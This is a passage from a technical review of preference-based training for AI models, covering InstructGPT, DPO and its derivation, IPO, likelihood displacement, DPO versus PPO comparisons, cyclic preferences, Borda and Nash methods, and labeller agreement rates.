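InstructGPT learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, so its win over GPT-3 does not show how much each contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. Its odds against GPT-3 were about 5.7 to 1. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, odds multiply, so the demonstration-only model should beat GPT-3 by about 2 to 1. By this rough calculation, comparisons contributed somewhat more than demonstrations. The term for pretraining text affects this estimate only slightly, because it hardly changed labellers' preferences.

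The 2019 experiments allow only an indirect estimate of the gain from human choices, by comparing models with a program that copied the first three sentences of each text. A model trained only on human-written summaries beat this program for 3% of Reddit posts and 11% of news articles. With 60,000 human choices added, it won for 25% of Reddit posts and 15% of news articles. The gain is large for Reddit and small for news, but it was measured by judges who favored copied text.

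To build their assistant, Bai and colleagues began with *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a helpful conversation. They used no human demonstrations, so the improvement after distillation came from comparisons. Workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers warned against assuming that this would hold for real tasks.

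A model trained on comparisons can outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations, whereas a model trained only to imitate them copies their weak examples along with the good ones. Stiennon and colleagues add that training on demonstrations does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, while a human judge does. Labellers gave a perfect score to 45% of the summaries from the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, compared with 20% for the same model trained only on Reddit users' summaries and 23% for the users' own summaries.

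But Reddit users wrote those summaries for free, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. A fair test would have required paying labellers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then training a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive, so their results do not show that comparisons are the better use of a labeller's time.

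## Training a policy on preferences without a reward model

Training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning to its scores takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. Direct methods skip both steps. They express the probability of the judge's answers in terms of the policy, then look for a policy that makes the actual answers likely. An early method of this kind dates from 2012, and the best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), appeared in 2023.

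### Closeness to a target policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like that policy's behavior. The program keeps a probability distribution over which policy is the target and updates it after each answer.

The update needs a distance between a clip and a policy. Let θ stand for the weights of a policy. The program simulates policy θ from the clip's first state, compares the two runs step by step, and adds up the differences between their states and between their actions. The average over many simulated runs is d(clip, θ). If θ is the target, the judge prefers clip A to clip B with probability

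P(A over B | θ) = Φ( (d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, and σ sets how often the judge makes mistakes. After several answers, the probability of a policy is

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) × P(first answer | θ) × P(second answer | θ) × …

where P(θ) is a starting distribution that favours small weights.

Suppose only two policies are possible, equally likely at first. Clip A is at distance 1 from the first policy and 2 from the second, and clip B's distances are the reverse. If σ is 1, a judge with the first policy in mind prefers A with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, and a judge with the second in mind prefers A with probability 0.16. When the judge chooses A, the first policy's probability rises from 50% to 84%. A second such answer would raise it to 97%.

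The method depends heavily on the distance. Wilson and colleagues added differences in position, speed and action, so the result changes with the units. Closeness to the target policy can also be a poor guide to quality. If that policy steers left around an obstacle, a run that drives straight into the obstacle may be closer to it than one that passes safely on the right.

The experiments could not reveal such problems because the judge was a program with a hand-written target policy. It measured the same distances and made mistakes by the same formula. With this judge, the method learned all four control tasks. In the mountain car task, it learned as much from 50 carefully chosen questions as from more than 500 random ones. On the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough, and on a bicycle-balancing task the choice of questions made little difference.

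### The DPO derivation

A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so it needs no separate distance measure. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used these probabilities to turn the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy.

They began with the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, written as an equation:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

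Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 responses of 40 tokens.

The formula gives the policy in terms of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

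r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · ln( π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · ln( π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Its missing zero point, which causes trouble when an agent can prolong a task, is what makes the derivation work. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and replacing π\* with the policy π in training, gives the loss for one comparison in which the judge chose A:

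loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))) ), where r̂(y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with r̂ as the reward. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent the preferences of any Bradley–Terry reward. Training requires the policy, a frozen reference model and a set of comparisons, but no value function and no responses generated during training.

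### The loss for one pair

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred response A a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response B one of −48. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The table shows two possible results of training:

| | Reference | First result | Second result |
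|---|---|---|---|
| ln π(A) | −50 | −46 | −53 |
| ln π(B) | −48 | −54 | −61 |
| r̂(A) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| r̂(B) | 0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Predicted P(A over B) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the first result, A has become more likely and B less likely, as intended. In the second, both A and B have become less likely, and the policy now produces A only a twentieth as often as the reference model did. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards.

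Each training step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a strength proportional to the probability that the policy implicitly assigns to B being the preferred response. That probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in both results. It would be 0.73 if the policy ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

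### Near-certain preferences

The derivation shows that DPO and the reward-model pipeline have the same ideal policy. According to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), this holds even if the judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, though the shared policy may then be wrong. The equivalence does require that some finite reward fits the comparisons best.

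If A is always preferred to B, the best-fitting reward gap between them is infinite. The optimal policy then never produces B, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If a judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour A about half the time. Preference datasets for language models often contain only one judgement per pair, so the recorded preference for each pair is always unanimous.

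Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward-model pipeline suffers less from this problem because reward models in practice underfit. Training stops, or a penalty on large values takes effect, long before the scores approach infinity, so the KL penalty is weighed against moderate scores. DPO has no reward model to underfit, though stopping the policy's training early can have some of the same effect.

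Their own remedy, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = ln( π(A)/π_ref(A) ) − ln( π(B)/π_ref(B) )

With β at 0.1, the target is 5. Both results in the table have an h of 10, so IPO would lower h, whereas DPO would keep raising it. The methods also differ when there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and A always wins. In that case, DPO's ideal policy produces A 100% of the time for every β. IPO's produces it 62% of the time if β is 1 and 99% if β is 0.1.

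They tested IPO only on artificial problems with three or four options. When each pair of three options had been compared once and the answers formed a consistent ranking, DPO ended up always choosing the top option, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The second result in the table is common in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it *likelihood displacement* and show that it can happen with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

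They explain this in terms of the vectors that represent tokens in a language model. This kind of training moves the model roughly in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common, including the negative meaning, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes".

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to an equally good response. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained the most probability. In a more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented this drop, and worked better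 than adding a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred responses. IPO did not prevent displacement in the one-word experiments, since its loss also depends only on the gap.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected responses became much less likely on test data too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that, to a close approximation, a response gains probability if it wins more often than the policy currently predicts. A preferred response that the policy already rates too highly will therefore lose probability.

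The DPO loss also doesn't control where the lost probability goes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. A policy that always writes the first response minimises the DPO loss. So does one that writes the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, although nobody has judged the third. This second policy would have an infinite KL penalty under the original objective. PPO would penalise the third response because it calculates the KL penalty on responses that the policy writes during training, whereas the DPO loss is calculated only on responses in the dataset.

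A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the example is extreme, but the same thing happened in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring the responses on which they agree. They prove, in a simplified setting, that with this method the comparisons need to cover only what a good policy would do, whereas the guarantees for DPO require them to cover what any policy might do.

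### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later studies mostly found the opposite:

| Study | Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | wins against Reddit users' summaries | 61% | 57% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | wins against human summaries of news articles | 36% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues | wins in direct comparison of dialogue replies | 30% | 42% |
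| Xu and colleagues | competition programming problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | average over 11 benchmarks, best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |

GPT-4 judged the summaries and the dialogue replies. Human judges also preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The test on news articles measured whether models trained on Reddit posts could summarise another kind of text.

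Differences in how well researchers tuned PPO probably explain much of the disagreement. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems before reinforcement learning and 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO. Larger batches, rescaled estimates of how much better each response did than expected, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised the share solved to 44.4%. Someone who tried only the basic version would have concluded that PPO was harmful. DPO has fewer parts to get wrong, which is an advantage for a small team.

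The programming results also provide little evidence about human preferences, because automatic tests decided which programs were correct. DPO, which scored 0% and produced meaningless code, had to learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs, while PPO could use the test results directly as rewards.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most careful comparison of the two methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method, using the same preference data from five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). The choice of data mattered far more. When they trained the model with DPO on 14 different datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the worst dataset left the model 5 points below where it had started.

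### Fixed and fresh comparisons

Even when PPO and DPO use the same comparisons, PPO gets extra information because the reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training. Xu and colleagues tested how much DPO would also gain from new responses. In each round, the latest model generated responses, a reward model ranked them, and they trained the model with DPO on those rankings.

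On dialogue, a separate reward model gave plain DPO an average score of 0.611, this repeated version 0.678 and PPO 0.718. On a safety dataset, plain DPO produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. The repeated version reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO. But the repeated version's responses became less helpful than plain DPO's, and PPO's were much more helpful than either.

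Fresh data therefore closes part of the gap, but it didn't help with programming. The model trained with repeated DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, fewer than the model it started from, even though the automatic tests were almost perfectly accurate. Repeated DPO also loses much of the original method's simplicity, because the new responses have to be judged. If a reward model is used for this, the method still requires reward modelling, although it avoids reinforcement learning.

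In 2026 both approaches remain in use. *DDO-RM* (2026) treats DPO as the standard direct method, but warns that comparing it with a method that uses a reward model is not like for like. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that DPO needs less memory but that its lack of fresh responses is a drawback. Researchers have produced many variants of the loss, including some that need no reference model and others that need no pairs, but *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the original loss and changes which pairs go into it. Reinforcement learning on learned rewards has also improved. DPPO, which is not a form of DPO, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this as the best result on the benchmark's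 community leaderboard.

The starting model can matter more than any of this. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Qwen model trained with DPO beat the original model 46.9% of the time. With supervised training before DPO, the rate was 82.0%, but supervised training alone reached 79.0%.

### From single responses to clips

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. Two clips of a robot usually start in different states, so the term does not cancel. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people judge clips by regret instead of summed reward.

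The negative of the regret of one action is its *advantage*, A\*(s, a), which measures how good the action is compared with following the best policy. Hejna and colleagues add a bonus to the objective for keeping the policy random, with a weight of α. The best policy then satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α · ln π\*(a|s)

Replacing each advantage in the regret model with this logarithm gives, leaving out discounting,

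P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (sum of ln π(a|s) in clip 1 − sum of ln π(a|s) in clip 2)))

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice. Suppose α is 1 and a policy gives the two actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the two in clip 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.09, so the predicted odds that the judge prefers clip 1 are 8 to 1.

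This also solves the problem of the missing zero point, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and a policy therefore cannot raise them all at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model. They also derive DPO as the special case in which each clip has one step and both clips start in the same state.

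With limited data, some policies that fit the comparisons perfectly favour actions nobody has judged, a weakness this loss shares with DPO's. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the rejected clip less weight, so that making both clips more likely lowers the loss.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two clips, on five of the six tasks it beat a method that learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning. When the robot saw only images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but the direct method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters. The preferences came from a program that judged clips by regret, which matched the direct method's assumption about how preferences are formed.

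Contrastive preference learning had mixed results on four walking and hopping datasets, each with 100 or 500 real human comparisons. It scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 89 and 87 for two methods with reward models, but only 48 on one walking dataset, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who judged the walking clips followed fixed rules that did not match regret. The policy could not learn from so few human comparisons alone, so they first trained a model of the person's choices to label more pairs. This model compared whole clips without scoring single steps, so it was not a reward model.

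## Preferences that no single reward can represent

Reward modeling and DPO both depend on the assumption that every response has a utility, though DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. But suppose judges compare three summaries and choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. No utilities can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each 60% preference requires a utility gap of about 0.41, so the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A would add up to about 1.22, but they must add up to zero.

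The best fit gives all three summaries the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. The problem is hard to detect from the training loss, because this prediction has an average loss of 0.693 and the correct one has 0.673. In a finite sample, one summary will get a slightly higher fitted utility by chance. A policy that maximises the fitted utility will always produce that summary, even though 60% of judges prefer one particular alternative to it.

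A policy can also choose at random. If it produces each summary a third of the time, its chance of beating A is the average of 50% (when it produces A), 40% (when it produces B) and 60% (when it produces C), which is 50%. The same holds against B and C, so no summary or mixture of summaries beats the equal mixture. Every unequal mixture loses to at least one of the three summaries.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

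A cycle does not require anyone to be inconsistent. Suppose three equally large groups of judges rank the summaries by different criteria:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about accuracy | A | B | C |
| Cares about coverage | B | C | A |
| Cares about style | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority is 67%, or 60% if everyone picks the summary they like less one time in five. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox, which *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses to compare training methods. With these three rankings, a cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the judges, even if the groups differ in size.

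Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward must also match the size of each majority.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when judges disagree, a fitted utility ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another response from the set. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a utility function flexible enough to take any values.

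If we ignore the small penalty on large utilities, the predicted number of wins for each response at the best fit equals its actual number, since otherwise changing its utility would lower the loss. A higher utility always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher utility.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it has the higher Borda count. The fitted utilities are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C:

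| Comparison | Judges who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A policy trained to maximise this utility produces B, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. B is defensible as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of judges rank A last. The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C in the data, A would have a higher utility than B.

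Judges can also exploit the rule. If slightly more than a third of those who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of Borda count.

Following the majority may be wrong too. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. The small benefit to the majority comes with a large loss to poorer students. The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from preference comparisons, since the data do not record how much each person cares.

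They tested the effect of pooling Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They gave reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. Their remedy is to predict a range of possible utilities for each reply and score the reply by the low end. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested the remedy only for scoring replies and did not use it to train a chatbot.

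### Ranking policies by wins

Some researchers did without a utility before the work on language models. In 2013 Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, proposed ranking whole policies by how often their trajectories win. A judge compares one trajectory from each of two policies, and the policy whose trajectory is more likely to win than to lose beats the other. The group included Cheng and Hüllermeier, who had worked on the 2012 framework.

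This rule can produce cycles even with a single, perfectly consistent judge. Suppose she ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies produces three of them with equal probability:

- Policy P produces trajectories 2, 4 and 9.
- Policy Q produces trajectories 1, 6 and 8.
- Policy R produces trajectories 3, 5 and 7.

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in five of the nine possible pairings. A utility for trajectories could represent this judge's preferences, so the cycle comes from counting wins.

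Busa-Fekete and colleagues' longer version of 2014 deals with cycles by ranking each policy by the number of rivals it beats, its *Copeland score*. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Generate seven new policies near the best ones so far.
2. Run them and compare their trajectories, counting an incomparable pair as half a win for each side. Stop sampling once the best three are clear with high probability.
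3. Keep those three and return to step 1.

They prove a guarantee for step 2 in terms of the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. With enough runs, the selected policies very probably include the whole Smith set or, if it has more than three members, all belong to it.

They then returned to the simulated cancer patients and the 2012 rule for comparing treatments. This time they also trained policies on Zhao and colleagues' rewards. Each method could use 10,000 simulated treatments. The researchers tested each resulting policy on 300 patients and repeated the whole process 100 times. No other method beat theirs on all three measures of toxicity, tumour size and death rate.

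So many patients died in this simulation that many pairs of treatments were incomparable. In a version with a less deadly illness, the new method and the 2012 policy iteration had higher survival rates than all the others, including the policies trained on rewards. But they collected no more total reward than constant or random doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. This supports the earlier doubts about the reward of −60 for a death, although a rule that puts survival first could be expected to do well on survival.

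A program made all the comparisons. The algorithm compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of another, so two policies with 100 trajectories each require 10,000 comparisons.

### Dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner

A similar problem arose in web search, where judgements are far easier to collect. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's results the user clicks. Yue and colleagues formalised this in 2009 as the *dueling bandits* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best option.

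Most early algorithms assumed a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Response A in the Borda example is a Condorcet winner, but none of the three summaries in the opening example is. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) used simulated users to test the assumption on random subsets of 136 ranking methods. The chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew.

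They replaced it with the *von Neumann winner*, a set of probabilities w for choosing among the options such that

sum over a of w(a) · P(a beats b) ≥ ½ for every option b

where P(a beats a) counts as ½. The equal mixture of the three summaries satisfies this condition. To see why a solution always exists, imagine a game in which two players each choose an option and the judge picks the winner. The players are in the same position, so neither can have a built-in advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that wins at least half the time against anything. Two players using it are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching. If there is a Condorcet winner, the strategy always chooses it.

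The von Neumann winner also avoids a weakness of both Borda and Copeland rankings, whose results can change when someone adds an exact copy of an option. In more than a million preference tables from the search data, Dudík and colleagues found that the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five options and usually used one or three. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work by Kreweras and Fishburn, who studied it as a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*.

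### When preferences are no harder than rewards

Comparisons contain less information than rewards, so one might expect learning from them to be harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it often is not, if a utility exists. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the judge. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, the interface does one of two things:

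- If the remaining reward functions nearly agree on the trajectory, it returns their value without asking anyone.
- If they disagree, it asks the judge to compare the trajectory several times with one fixed trajectory, converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

The agent needs no more practice than it would with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate the answer has to be, but it does not grow with the number of practice runs.

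The proof requires a known formula that links utility differences to choices, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, and the probability of choosing the better trajectory must keep rising noticeably as the difference grows. A judge who never makes mistakes violates the second condition, because her answers reveal only a ranking of the trajectories. As in the 2012 framework, a ranking is not enough to evaluate gambles. The number of questions in the guarantee grows with the inverse square of the probability curve's smallest slope. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope is 0.25 for equal utilities and less than 0.007 for a difference of 5, which multiplies the number of questions by about 1,400. "No harder" therefore describes only how the number of questions grows, and the constants can be very large.

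If no utility exists, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner. They set up a game in which two players each act in their own copy of the environment, and the judge's preference between the two trajectories is the payoff. When the preference depends only on the final states, existing algorithms can solve this game efficiently in small environments. Preferences over whole trajectories require a more specialised algorithm and further assumptions.

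### Nash learning for language models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this game to language models. They trained a *preference model* instead of a reward model. It takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent cycles because it does not score each response separately. With unlimited data, its predictions also do not depend on which other responses were in the training set, unlike in the Borda example, where C changed the ranking of A and B.

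The policy then looks for the Nash equilibrium, with a KL penalty of strength τ for leaving the reference model. In each round, their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the reference model and then shifts probability towards responses that beat the blend:

blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ blend(y) · e^(η · P(y beats blend))

Here η is the step size. In the three-summary example, suppose the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, while the reference model produces all three equally often. If η is 1 and τ is 0.1, the blend is about 76% A, 12% B and 12% C. Against the blend, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The new policy is about 76% A, 11% B and 13% C. C gains the most because it beats A, which the policy overuses.

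A policy that trains against itself may circle around the equilibrium instead of reaching it if nothing keeps it close to the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that repeated training with a form of IPO can oscillate forever when preferences contain a cycle. It recommends using fewer of the policy's own responses or staying closer to a fixed reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that the distance between Nash-MD's latest policy and the equilibrium of the penalised game shrinks at least in proportion to 1 over the number of rounds. Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a large model.

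For their experiment on summarising Reddit posts, they used a practical version in which the policy competes against a blend with a fixed weight on the reference model. PaLM 2, a large language model, compared the results with those of an ordinary RLHF model:

| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
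| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference model only) | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is the best result from several settings, and the next higher setting did only about as well as RLHF. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods individually and wrote that they were not trying to show that one was better. They also did not check whether the preferences contained cycles, so the gain may have causes other than cycles.

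Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) simplified the game to a single player in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that one policy can learn by competing with itself because both players face the same problem, although the guarantee covers the average of the policy's past versions. In practice, the agent produces several trajectories, a judge or preference model compares every pair, and each trajectory's share of wins becomes its reward. For example, a trajectory that beats two of three others gets a reward of 2/3. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on these rewards.

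On simulated control tasks, this method learned from fewer samples than one that kept retraining a reward model, and it did about equally well when some answers were wrong. It also learned a timing-dependent goal of collecting as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of a run without exceeding a limit in the last quarter. When Swamy and colleagues built a cycle by pooling simulated groups, their agent consistently found the right mixture, while the reward-model agent always settled on a single behaviour.

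*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) extends the idea without changing the language model. It samples several responses to each prompt and calculates the equilibrium among them. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, whereas a reward model would calculate only 16 scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash training to image generators. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models preferences as a ranking plus a cyclic part. On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among the others, its model found the dominant response faster than an earlier general preference model and ended up more accurate.

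### How common cycles are

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from cycles that researchers built themselves. The test sets in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) contain 216 to 363 cycles each, made from ratings of responses on four criteria. The researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. Success on these test sets shows that a model can learn cycles, but not that people's choices contain them.

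If three people rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so about seven would form a cycle on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are more popular than others. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses when there are three judges. But real judges do not rank at random, and a cycle among poor responses does no harm if one good response beats them all.

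Rates of cyclic preferences have been measured mainly for AI judges. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) finds cycles in up to 6.7% of samples, even with leading models as judges, and attributes them mainly to random error. If a judge has a consistent ranking of three responses but independently gets each comparison wrong with probability e, its answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of about 7% is therefore enough to produce cycles in 6.7% of such triples, which supports this explanation.

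*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) links cycles in AI judgements to the order in which the judge sees the responses. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles from the data improved results on several tasks, which also suggests that most of the cycles were noise.

Psychologists have found cycles in people's choices since Tversky's 1969 experiments, but preference datasets for language models are badly suited to detecting them. A labeller who ranks four to nine responses, as Ouyang and colleagues' did, cannot express a cycle. If people judge single pairs instead, errors create false cycles. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even if they shared one ranking and disagreed only because of random mistakes, about 13% of triples would form a cycle. Finding a real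 cycle therefore takes many judgements of the same three pairs, which most datasets do not contain.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large reward-model project, accepts that human preferences are often cyclic, but it corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles and leaves models that can represent them for future work. On present evidence, this is a reasonable choice for a general assistant, because Nash methods need many more comparisons and nobody has shown that their gains on language tasks come from cycles in human preferences.

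The benefit of a mixture is also limited. Whichever of the three summaries a user receives, 60% of judges would still have preferred another one. Mixing only prevents the same people from losing every time. If the cycle comes from pooling groups with different tastes, it would be better to find out which group the user belongs to. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes a step in this direction by explaining the apparent cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, which it recovers from the pooled choices. Each ranking can be represented by an ordinary utility function.

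## Errors in human comparisons and the signals added to them

PbRL began from the premise that people can compare two behaviours more easily and reliably than they can score either one. Work on language models tested this premise on a large scale, because labellers made hundreds of thousands of comparisons and researchers could check them against one another.

### How often labellers agree

Trained labellers choosing between two responses usually agree about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they chose at random. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a lower rate, partly because it allowed ties and counted half an agreement when only one of the two annotators called a tie.

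| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labellers | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers, easiest pairs | about 80% |
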